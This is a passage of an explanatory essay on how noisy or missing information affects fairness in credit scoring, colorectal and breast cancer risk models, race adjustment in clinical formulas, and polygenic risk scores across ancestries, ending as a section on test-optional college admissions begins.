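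The model also assumes that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is and allow for it. They are not allowed to use race for this, but they can see how thin a file is. The model leaves out interest rates, although a real lender might charge a doubtful applicant a higher rate instead of refusing the loan. Equal precision may also be impossible, because if half of the gap in accuracy comes from chance, no credit file could remove that half.

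A second simulation removes everything lenders know about applicants except their credit scores. Wrong refusals rise from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income ones. An automated lender that saved money by looking only at scores would therefore turn away many more good borrowers in these groups.

The losses may also build up over time. People who can't get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it, so their files stay thin and their next score is noisy too. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". Economists also use "hysteresis" to describe unemployment that persists because people have been out of work.

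### The rest of the approval gap

Even if credit scores were equally precise for both groups, minority applicants would still be 9.1 percentage points less likely to get a mortgage. In the model, this is mostly because their average creditworthiness is lower. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, provide the best evidence on how such differences arise. They linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, so they could use self-reported race instead of guessing it.

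In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0, on a scale from 300 to 850, was 746 for Asian, 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black people. The gap between Black and White people was already 95 points at age 25. Late payments explain about 65% of the gap, and differences in the kinds of credit people start with explain very little. By age 30, 73% of Black people had been at least 90 days late on an account in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White people. The most common cause was unpaid household bills, such as phone and electricity. Income and wealth explain at most about a third of these differences in repayment.

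A group can have a lower average score because its members miss more payments, even if the score is just as informative about them, so a gap in average scores isn't evidence of an information disparity. The scores are also not calibrated by race. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind on some account in the next four years. Bakker and colleagues calculate that adding race to the score would widen the gap in average scores from about 100 to 130 points.

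Noise can produce this pattern without favouritism. The employer in Aigner and Cain's model moves its estimates towards each group's average. A score that ignores race can't do this, so it tends to overrate people from a group with noisier signals and a lower average. Blattner and Nelson show in simulations that noise alone can make default rates differ between groups at the same score.

Bakker and colleagues note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants. The two results may be compatible, because these applicants have better credit than the population as a whole.

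### People without a score, and data from outside the file

A lender that relies on scores knows as little about people with no credit record as the lender in the extreme example knew about group B. In 2015, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, estimated that 11% of adults had no credit record in 2010. The CFPB has since said that the figure should be roughly halved, to 5.8% according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. In the latest estimates, for December 2020, 2.7% of adults had no record and another 9.8% had one too sparse or out of date to score, according to *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. Together, these two groups made up about 32 million people, or one adult in eight.

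Bakker and colleagues found that 94% of Black people had a credit file by age 30, compared with 91% of the population, so lacking a file is not mainly a racial problem. At that age, Black people had an average of 10 accounts and White people had 11. This fits the finding that the hardest files to predict from are thin ones that include a default, rather than ones that are merely short.

Rent, bank-account and phone records could fill in some of the missing information. In the example of good and bad borrowers, suppose the lender counts rent and phone bills as two more accounts. Someone with a perfect record on all three would score 0.77 instead of 0.6, enough for a loan from a lender with a cutoff of 0.75. But someone with one clean loan who fell behind on their rent would drop from 0.6 to 0.36. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 would have approved that person before counting the rent. Unpaid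 household bills already lower Black people's scores considerably, so added data could reduce approvals for some of the people it was meant to help.

Extra data also doesn't help if it repeats what lenders already know. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans (small, expensive, short-term loans that usually don't appear in the main credit bureaus' files), but the difference in accuracy between the groups did not shrink. A possible reason, based on earlier research they cite, is that payday borrowers tend to be behind on their ordinary debts as well, so their credit files already show the trouble. Blattner and Nelson think bank-account data might do better, because it shows money coming in and going out even when someone has never borrowed.

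Lenders could also create the missing records. Blattner, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, suggests that banks approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Such experiments carry the risk to borrowers that Garg and colleagues point out.

### Unequal effects in US lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. For nearly fifty years, its implementing regulation also referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others. Lawyers call this disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the wording to 1977 and links its removal to a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact rules across the government.

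The CFPB published the change to Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. Even before then, the agency had stopped using disparate impact in its fair-lending work and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Courts could still read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

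Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule doesn't change. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule is therefore likely to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Mortgage lenders can still face claims over unequal effects, and so can other lenders in states whose laws allow such claims. Neither federal act treats low income itself as a protected characteristic, so a claim about noisy scores would normally have to concern race or another protected group.

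In a disparate-impact case, a lender can usually defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. Better data seems to be such an alternative, because it could let a lender approve more good borrowers from the disadvantaged group without taking on more defaults. But a court would have to decide whether an alternative can include information the lender doesn't yet have, and how much the lender should have to spend on it. The argument looks strongest for records the lender could readily buy, and weakest for records it could create only by making risky loans.

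The challenger would also need evidence that the proposed data works. Based on Blattner and Nelson's results, payday-loan records would fail that test, as would separate models for each group, which would also require the lender to use race. A more accurate algorithm has a stronger case if it approves more minority applicants at the same default rate, even though it leaves most of the accuracy gap in place.

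## Colorectal cancer risk when family history is poorly recorded

Having one parent, sibling or child with colorectal cancer roughly doubles a person's own risk, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer* (Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues, 2017). A risk score can use family history only if someone has recorded it, and these records are less complete for some groups of patients than for others. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found that a score without race underestimated Black patients' risk of colorectal cancer. Adding race corrected the average prediction for these patients but hardly helped to identify which of them would get the disease.

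### Who has a family history on file

Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues examined the electronic records of 522,105 primary care patients in two US health systems in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (2022). At the University of Utah, 42.8% of White patients and 17.3% of Black patients had any family history of cancer on file. At NYU Langone in New York, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. An empty field can mean that no relative had cancer, that the patient didn't know, or that nobody asked. The researchers doubt that differences in cancer rates explain the gap, because they found the same pattern among patients with and without a personal history of cancer.

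Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, suggest that mistrust of doctors and families' reluctance to discuss illness contribute to these gaps in the records. They studied software that searches records for patients who should have a genetic evaluation, such as those with a close relative who had colorectal cancer before the age of 50. Among Utah patients with a family history of cancer on file, 10.6% of Black patients and 10.0% of White patients qualified. Combined with the figures above, these rates imply that the software would pick out about 1.8% of all Black patients and 4.3% of all White patients. This difference comes almost entirely from how many patients in each group had a family history of cancer on file.

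Records can also contain false entries. *Adaptation and pilot implementation of a hereditary cancer risk-assessment tool* compared 339 patients' own answers with the histories that genetic counsellors took. Twelve per cent of the patients reported a parent, sibling or child with ovarian cancer, but the counsellors recorded such a relative for only 6%.

### How poor recording drains information

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a close relative with colorectal cancer. Over ten years, 3% of those 1,000 and 1% of the other 9,000 will develop the disease, which makes 120 cases in each group. A's records are accurate. The table compares them with two kinds of faulty records in B. In the first, doctors have recorded "no" for half of the people with an affected relative. In the second, they have also recorded "yes" for 500 people without one.

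The odds ratio is the odds of cancer among people with a recorded history divided by the odds among everyone else. If it is 1, the record doesn't help predict cancer. The last column gives the variance of the risk scores, which shows how well they separate people.

| Records | People with "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Odds ratio | Variance, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (A) | 1,000 | 3.0% | 1.00% | 3.1 | 100% |
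| Half of histories missed (B) | 500 | 3.0% | 1.11% | 2.8 | 47% |
| Half missed, 500 false (B) | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.11% | 1.8 | 20% |

Missed histories make a "no" slightly less reassuring, because the 9,500 people recorded as "no" now include 500 with a 3% risk. The odds ratio hardly changes, but the score's variance falls by more than half because the score identifies only half as many high-risk people. False entries also make a "yes" less informative.

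A developer might fit one model to both groups without including group membership. If the only fault in B's records is missed family histories, the model gives everyone with a recorded "no" the pooled risk of 1.05%, which is too high for A and too low for B. It therefore predicts 125 cases in A and 115 in B, although each group will have 120.

If the developer includes group membership, the model can assign people with a recorded "no" a risk of 1.00% in A and 1.11% in B, which makes the predicted total correct for each group. But the 500 members of B with an unrecorded affected relative still get a score of 1.11% instead of 3%, because nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 9,000 people with that score.

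### Family history in the Southern Community Cohort Study

Zink and colleagues used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 with no previous colorectal cancer. The study recruited people between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres in twelve southern US states. About 69% of the adults were Black and the rest were White. Over the next ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the White participants developed colorectal cancer, according to follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records.

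Black participants were more likely than White participants not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%). They were also less likely to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%), even though they developed the disease slightly more often. The main analysis grouped "don't know" with "no". After adjustment for age, a known family history raised the odds of cancer for White participants (odds ratio 1.74) but not for Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

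Family history does appear to matter for Black people. Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues followed 75,999 women in the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of women past menopause, and excluded those with missing family histories. About 14% of Black women and 15% of White women reported a close relative with colorectal cancer. Risk was 80% higher for Black women with such a relative than for those without, and 31% higher for White women. The 80% figure is very uncertain because only 98 Black women developed the disease, but its 95% confidence interval (10% to 193%) is entirely above zero.

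Poor recording is therefore a plausible reason for the odds ratio of 0.98, but missed histories can't fully explain it. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants really had an affected relative, the share White participants reported, and the true odds ratio was 1.74. Missed histories would then lower it only to about 1.71. False entries would lower it more, but about six in ten recorded histories would have to be wrong to lower it to 1.29, the top of the 95% confidence interval for Black participants. Chance has probably exaggerated the difference between the groups.

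Zink and colleagues also considered other causes. When they added education, income and health insurance to the model, family history still predicted cancer better for White participants. The same was true when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer or grouped it with "yes". They conclude that underreporting is an important contributor, but accept that other effects may have played a part.

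The researchers also checked whether missed cancer diagnoses could have affected the result, and the result held under other definitions of the outcome. But these checks can only use diagnosed cancers. If doctors miss more cancers in Black patients, a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate their risk even if it includes race.

### What adding race changed

Zink and colleagues then built two models to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The race-adjusted model also included whether a participant was Black and allowed the effect of family history to differ by race.

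In the race-blind model, a known family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the race-adjusted model, it multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.02 for Black participants. Among people without a known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants. Missed family histories can explain only a little of this difference. Even if one in ten of these Black participants had an affected relative and therefore 1.8 times the odds, the group's average odds would be only about 8% higher. Zink and colleagues also point to differences in screening, access to care and environment.

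They set aside half of the data for testing and compared the models on it. One measure was AUC, the chance that someone who develops the cancer gets a higher risk score than someone who doesn't.

| | Race-blind | Race-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of the top half of predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, everyone | 0.606 | 0.613 |

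Since 69% of the participants were Black, the first row implies that the race-blind model put about 48% of Black participants and 55% of White participants in the top half. With race included, the shares were about 54% and 41%. The race-blind model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants, and the race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both. If doctors offered screening to everyone above a fixed risk, more Black patients would therefore qualify under the race-adjusted model.

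Yet the model is hardly better at distinguishing Black participants at higher risk from those at lower risk. Multiplying all their odds by 1.38 doesn't change their order, so a clinic with room to screen 1,000 of its Black patients would choose almost the same 1,000 with either model. Race adjustment recalibrates the scores within a group but doesn't refine them. Refining them would require new facts about individuals, which a clinic could get by interviewing patients again, using genetic tests or, with consent, checking relatives' records.

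Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, found the same pattern in data on 931,186 women. Among Black women screened every year, a model without race predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred, while a model with race predicted the right number. But the AUC for Black women barely changed, from 0.656 without race to 0.653 with it. Including race raised the share of Black women rated as intermediate or high risk from 24.1% to 58.5%. As a result, that group included 75.3% of Black women's advanced cancers instead of 47.5%, but many more healthy women might also have extra scans.

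### The dispute over race in clinical formulas

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had kept it, for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they thought the loss of accuracy from removing it would be unfair to underserved patients.

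The case for removing race adjustments is partly that some have harmed patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes a kidney formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. Lung formulas treated a lower lung capacity as normal for Black patients, although pollution, poverty or dangerous work might have caused it. These adjustments made Black patients look healthier, whereas the one in the colorectal cancer model raises their estimated risk.

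Race is also a crude category, and critics worry that using it encourages doctors to see social differences as biological. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes how awkward it is to have to ask or guess whether a patient is "Black, White, or other" to calculate their risk of heart disease.

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving out race would harm patients of all races, because more accurate knowledge of each patient's risk can only improve decisions if doctors choose the best treatment for that risk. Manski adds that a predictor must be associated with the disease but needn't cause it. For example, doctors use family history without knowing how much of its effect comes from genes and how much from a shared environment.

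This argument assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which is false when patients compete for a transplant. It also assumes that the predictions are accurate, which is false if the model predicts the wrong outcome. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race lowered the true positive rate for Black patients from 0.535 to 0.432. Admission depends on both doctors' decisions and patients' health, so if hospitals admit too few Black patients, a model that includes race can reproduce that error.

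Even when a model predicts a suitable outcome, better calibration doesn't always lead to better decisions. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, predicted whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery. Adding race improved the model's calibration for Black patients, but its AUC for them fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and the estimated benefit of using it to guide their care also fell slightly. The study included only 554 Black patients, so these declines could be due to chance.

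Including race may also matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that most people get the same screening recommendation with or without race in the model. Most of the others are near the cutoff, where the benefits of screening only slightly outweigh the harms. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) add that race may matter more when care is rationed.

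Removing race from a medical formula can help a group in one setting and harm it in another. Horsfall and colleagues report estimates that race-neutral lung function formulas would double the number of Black adults eligible for disability payments. But when researchers gave US surgeons hypothetical cases, race-neutral formulas cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. Recent guidance therefore recommends judging each formula by its purpose and effects.

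### Replacing race with better measurements

Some researchers are trying to measure what race stands in for. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) did this for lung capacity with data on 159,893 healthy adults in Britain and the United States. Standard formulas use age, sex and height, but people of the same height can have different body proportions. In the US data, adding race to such a formula reduced the average error for Black participants by 29.5%. The reduction was 20.5% when the formula already included sitting height, and 0.9% when it also included waist circumference.

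Unlike race, these measurements also distinguish between members of the same group. But they didn't replace race in the British data, where adding it to a formula that already included both measurements still reduced the error for Black participants by 40.3%. Predicting lung capacity more accurately also doesn't show whether that capacity is healthy, since harmful surroundings in childhood can affect both a person's build and their lungs.

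In *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study*, Scott, Terry and Gu (2026) replaced race in a risk model with neighbourhood measures, such as local deprivation and residents' views of the area. The new model predicted breast cancer about as well as one that used race, but neither predicted it well, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.62. About two thirds of participants had no data on the survey measures, so the researchers estimated the missing answers.

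A neighbourhood average can also be wrong for the person being assessed. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* raises this objection to the deprivation index, an optional input in a new race-free heart risk formula. Patients may not prefer such substitutes for race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 75% were comfortable with clinical calculators using race or ethnicity, but only 47% with calculators using postcodes.

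## Genetic risk scores outside European ancestry

A doctor who doesn't know a patient's family history could try to estimate inherited risk from the patient's DNA. A polygenic score does this by adding up the small effects of many common genetic variants. But researchers have learned those effects mostly from people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for others, especially people of African ancestry. Reading more of the patient's DNA doesn't solve this, because researchers don't know enough about how that DNA affects the patient's risk.

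### A weighted sum of variants

At many places in the genome, some people carry a version of the DNA that slightly raises the risk of a disease. We inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of it. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without the disease at each of these places and estimates how much each copy changes the odds. The polygenic score is then

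score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ,

where each g is the number of copies and each w is a weight, usually the logarithm of the odds ratio for one copy. Suppose one copy of a variant multiplies the odds by 1.10 and one copy of another multiplies them by 1.05. Someone with two copies of the former and one of the latter has a score of 0.24, which means 1.27 times the odds of someone with neither variant.

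This sum becomes an absolute risk, such as a 5% chance of cancer by age 60, only when combined with the rate of the disease among people of that age and group.

### Why the weights work less well elsewhere

The variant in a risk score is often not the one that affects the disease. It may be a nearby marker that people tend to inherit along with the causal variant, and the strength of that link varies between populations. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the squared correlation between the two variants is 0.8 in the population where researchers found the marker and 0.6 in another. The marker then explains 25% less of the variation in the second population, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both. In African populations, which are more genetically diverse, neighbouring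 variants stay correlated over shorter stretches of DNA.

Variants can also be more common in one population than in another. If a share p of a population's chromosomes carry a variant with weight w, the variant contributes 2p(1 − p)w² to the variance of the score. That is 0.5w² when p is 0.5 but only 0.095w² when p is 0.05, so a variant that separates people well in one population may hardly do so in another. A study of Europeans can also miss some variants entirely. Ojewunmi and Fatumo (2025), in *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data*, mention variants of the gene APOL1 that raise the risk of kidney disease and occur almost only in people of African descent. They report that people of European ancestry make up 86% of participants in the genome-wide association studies in the GWAS Catalog.

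To see how much these differences matter by themselves, Wang and Guo's team simulated traits for about 350,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, and gave every causal variant the same effect in everyone. They measured a score's accuracy as the share of variation in a trait that it explains. Scores trained on Europeans kept 91% of their accuracy in people of South Asian ancestry, 77% in people of East Asian ancestry and 46% in people of African ancestry. For real traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, differences in variant frequencies and correlations accounted for 70 to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry. The rest may come from differences in the variants' effects or in people's environments.

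Studying more Europeans doesn't close the accuracy gap between groups. When the researchers varied the size of the European training sample between 100,000 and 300,000 people, larger samples raised accuracy by the same proportion in every group, so the absolute difference grew.

Genetic scores can lose more predictive power in real data. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* covers 52 traits, including social and behavioural ones, and finds that scores keep 24% of their predictive power in people of African ancestry, 37% in those of East Asian ancestry and 51% in those of South Asian ancestry.

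These are averages over broad groups, and accuracy also varies within each group. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* finds that accuracy falls steadily with a person's genetic distance from the training sample, even among people of European ancestry. However, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, compared predictions with people's actual traits and found that genetic distance explained only about 0.5% of the variation in individual errors for height. That percentage is low partly because any one person's error is largely luck. But for most of the 15 traits, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more than genetic distance did, which suggests that collecting DNA from more populations will not remove every difference in accuracy.

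### Prostate cancer

One of the best-studied polygenic scores uses 269 variants to predict prostate cancer. Researchers built it from 107,247 men with the disease and 127,006 without. Of all these men, 76% had European ancestry and 9% had African ancestry. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *From inherited susceptibility to tumor state* that, among men of European ancestry, those in the top tenth of scores had 5.06 times the odds of prostate cancer compared with those in the middle. Among men of African ancestry, they had 3.74 times the odds.

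*Validation of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score* (Chen, Darst and colleagues, 2022) tested the score on other men, including 31,925 with prostate cancer. The odds ratios were lower, at 3.8 for European, 3.2 for Hispanic and 2.8 for African ancestry. The score also worked better in younger men. Among men aged 55 or under, the odds ratio was 7.1 for European and 3.8 for African ancestry. Among men over 70, it was 2.8 for European and 2.2 for African ancestry. Comparing ancestry groups that differ in age could therefore make an effect of age look like an effect of ancestry.

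### Centring a score by ancestry

Average scores also differ between populations, and the differences can be very misleading. Hanson, Kobes and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score*, found that African Americans' average diabetes score was more than four standard deviations above European Americans'. By the study's main estimate of the score's effect, that difference would mean nearly six times the risk, but African Americans developed diabetes at only 1.9 times the European American rate. A clinic that used the raw scores with a cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag almost all its African American patients and hardly any others.

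Centring removes this difference by subtracting the score expected from a person's ancestry. Huang, Kurniansyah and colleagues (2026), in *Admixture-informed polygenic risk reporting using the ePRS framework*, calculate the expected score as a weighted average of the mean scores in the populations a person descends from. If those means are 2 and 3, someone with three quarters of their ancestry from the lower-scoring population has an expected score of 2.25, so an actual score of 2.65 gives a centred score of 0.40. A similar adjustment removed nearly all of the gap in average diabetes scores that Hanson and colleagues had found.

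But Huang and colleagues say that their method isn't meant to choose better variants or update the weights. Centring, like adding race to the colorectal cancer model, doesn't help distinguish between people with the same ancestry.

Ranking people within their own ancestry group doesn't help with this either. Suppose each standard deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds of disease by 2.2 in one group and by 1.8 in another. If scores follow a normal distribution and the disease is fairly uncommon, the top tenth will include 31% of future cases in the first group and 24% in the second. A clinic that invited the top tenth of each group for screening would have equal selection rates but unequal true positive rates.

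Centring may also remove a real difference in risk. Among men without prostate cancer, the average score for men of African ancestry corresponded to 2.19 times the risk of the average score for men of European ancestry, and men of African ancestry have the highest rates of the disease in the United States. A clinic that centres the score therefore has to restore this difference by using each group's own cancer rates.

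### Fixed cutoffs and background risk

Doctors often offer screening or treatment to people whose absolute risk is above a cutoff. As in hiring, a weaker calibrated score keeps predicted risks closer to the group's average, so fewer people cross a cutoff well above that average. The table shows this for groups of 10,000 men with a 10% cutoff, using the same odds ratios and assumptions as before. Without a score, every man would get his group's average risk and nobody would be screened.

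| Average risk | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Men above the cutoff | Future cases among them | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 1,010 | 157 | 31% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 700 | 94 | 19% |
| 8% | 1.8 | 2,500 | 373 | 47% |
| 8% | 2.2 | 2,490 | 435 | 54% |

When both groups have an average risk of 5%, the weaker score finds 63 fewer cases than the stronger one. But if the group with the weaker score has an average risk of 8%, its score finds more than twice as many cases as the stronger score does in the other group. Risks in the 8% group are also more spread out in absolute terms, because a given odds ratio adds more percentage points to a high risk than to a low one.

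A score can be more useful in one group than in another and still be much less useful there than it should be. If this group's score were as good as the other group's, the clinic could find 62 more cases in this group while screening about the same number of men.

Chen and colleagues' estimates for US men show both effects. They combined the 269-variant score with each group's cancer and death rates to find the age at which a man's risk of prostate cancer reaches 5%.

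| Polygenic score | European ancestry | African ancestry | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 57 | 55 | 60 |
| Middle fifth | 69 | 63 | 71 |
| Bottom tenth | over 85 | 74 | over 85 |

Being in the top tenth of scores rather than the middle brings that age forward by 12 years for men of European ancestry and by 8 years for men of African ancestry. But if doctors began screening at a risk of 5%, the score would select a larger share of men of African ancestry at age 60, because the top three tenths of them have reached 5% by then, compared with only the top tenth of men of European ancestry.

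Fu, Kachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing the Utility of Polygenic Risk Scores using Absolute Risk Models*, propose a measure of usefulness that accounts for background risk, based on how steeply absolute risk changes with the score. For an uncommon disease, this slope is roughly the person's risk times the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the example above, one standard deviation adds about 3.9 percentage points at a risk of 5% with the stronger score, and 4.7 points at a risk of 8% with the weaker one. They modelled breast and prostate cancer with data from All of Us, a large and diverse US research programme, and from the national cancer registry. For prostate cancer, the measure was twice as high for African Americans as for European Americans, and for deaths from the disease it was seven times as high, although the scores were least accurate for African Americans.

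Screening by a score may not save lives, even if risk rises steeply with the score. In Chen and colleagues' data, the score didn't consistently distinguish aggressive prostate cancers from slow-growing ones, which may never need treatment. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which a polygenic score predicted spread or death less well than a blood test in midlife (an AUC of 0.63 against 0.78) and added nothing to the blood test's prediction. They describe a British trial, BARCODE1, which scanned and biopsied 468 men with scores in the top tenth and found cancer in 40% of them. All the men had European ancestry, and the trial had no comparison group.

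Not every group with a weaker score has a higher background risk. Black and White women in the US get breast cancer at about the same rate, according to *Addition of polygenic risk score to a risk calculator*, although Black women are 40% more likely to die of it. If the aim is to find women who will develop the disease, Black women have no extra background risk to make up for a weaker score.

In *Genetic and Nongenetic Risk Factors for Breast Cancer Risk Estimation*, a study of African women, background risk was low, with an average estimated lifetime risk of 3.4% for women without breast cancer. At a 10% cutoff, a model that used common and rare genetic variants flagged 5.0% of the women with breast cancer and 0.6% of those without. Adding non-genetic risk factors raised these shares to 12.0% and 3.3%, so 88% of the women with cancer still fell below the cutoff.

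### Diabetes and weaker competing predictors

A polygenic score can also add more to risk prediction in one group than in another because doctors' other predictors are less accurate there. Hanson and colleagues followed about 21,000 African American and European American adults who didn't have diabetes at the start. They compared eight polygenic scores and focused on the best one, which uses over a million variants and comes from a study of several ancestries. They tested how much it added to a prediction based on age, sex, parents' diabetes, body mass index (BMI) and fasting blood sugar.

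The hazard ratio in the table compares the rates at which people with higher and lower scores develop diabetes. The C statistic is a version of AUC for studies that follow people over time. Net benefit counts the future cases a doctor would correctly select for prevention, minus a penalty for false positives. The table gives the improvement in net benefit over a range of cutoffs.

| | African American | European American |
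|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio per 5,000 risk variants | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| Gain in C statistic from the polygenic score | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Gain in net benefit from the polygenic score | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gain in C statistic from BMI | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Gain in net benefit from BMI | 2.5% | 10.8% |

The polygenic score is more weakly related to diabetes in African Americans, yet it adds at least as much to the prediction. BMI is less informative about their risk, which leaves more for the score to contribute, and their higher rate of diabetes also increases what it adds. But the group differences in what the score adds could easily be due to chance, so the results are better evidence that the score is about as useful for African Americans than that it is more useful. All the African American participants came from cohorts used to train the score. The figures for the score are corrected for this,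 but Hanson and colleagues caution that the correction may be imprecise. A large gain from one predictor also doesn't mean that the complete prediction is equally good across groups, since the gain may only reflect how little the other predictors contribute.

In Wang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of UK Biobank, the true positive rate for diabetes unexpectedly rose with genetic distance from the training sample, while the share of flagged people who had diabetes stayed roughly constant. The researchers applied the same raw cutoff to everyone. If people further from the training sample have higher average scores and more diabetes, both results could occur without the score being any better at separating people with diabetes from those without it.

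### How far the gap has narrowed

*Characterizing prostate cancer risk through multi-ancestry genome-wide discovery* derives a newer 451-variant prostate cancer score from 156,319 men with the disease, with 57% more cases of non-European ancestry than earlier studies. Each standard deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds of prostate cancer by 1.8 in men of African ancestry and 2.2 in men of European ancestry. If scores are normally distributed, men in the top tenth have about 2.9 times the risk of men in the middle for African ancestry and 4.2 times for European ancestry. Chen and colleagues' odds ratios for the older score were 2.8 and 3.8, so on this rough comparison the new score is better for both groups but the gap hasn't narrowed.

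A prostate cancer risk score gave more encouraging results in All of Us. *Validation and context-dependent effects of a prostate cancer polygenic risk score* (2026) covers 7,577 men with prostate cancer in six ancestry groups. The odds ratio per standard deviation ranged from 1.61 for Middle Eastern ancestry, a very uncertain estimate, to 2.19 for the group labelled American. Fred Hutch's *Same DNA, different risk* (2026) reports that in several ancestry groups, men in the top tenth of scores had roughly four times the risk of men with average scores. The score also predicted diagnoses better among men who had recently seen a doctor, probably because some of the other men had undiagnosed cancers.

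Progress on other diseases is uneven. New scores for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, explain 56% more variation in people of African ancestry than earlier scores, according to *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation*. But their AUC for this group is only 0.57, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for European and East Asian ancestry. Adding more variants doesn't always help. Zheng and colleagues report that a genome-wide prostate cancer score did no better than the 269-variant score in men of European or African ancestry.

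Even a small study can help if it includes people of the ancestry for which the score will be used. *Genome-wide association study of childhood B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia* compared a score trained on children of African ancestry with one made from variants found in Europeans. Among other children of African ancestry, those in the top tenth of the African-trained score had 2.84 times the odds of leukaemia of those in the bottom half. With the European score, the odds were 1.56 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

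But "African ancestry" is a very broad category. Ojewunmi and Fatumo describe cholesterol scores trained on African Americans that did better than European or multi-ancestry scores among Zulu people in South Africa. In Uganda, that advantage held for only one of the cholesterol measures. The Zulu and Ugandan groups differed in variant frequencies, age, weight and how many lived in cities. Between 2012 and 2022, the H3Africa research programme studied about 118,000 people in 30 African countries, about as many as the developers of the 269-variant score used as controls for a single disease.

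## College admissions with and without test scores

Most US colleges stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the two national admissions tests, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Critics had long objected to the tests because richer students score higher on average and can pay for preparation. Colleges that drop the test usually hope to admit more disadvantaged students, whereas a lender might leave out information to exclude a group. Whether the colleges succeed depends on how much the rest of an application reveals about disadvantaged students and how many of them could have taken the test.

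### Several signals and a barrier

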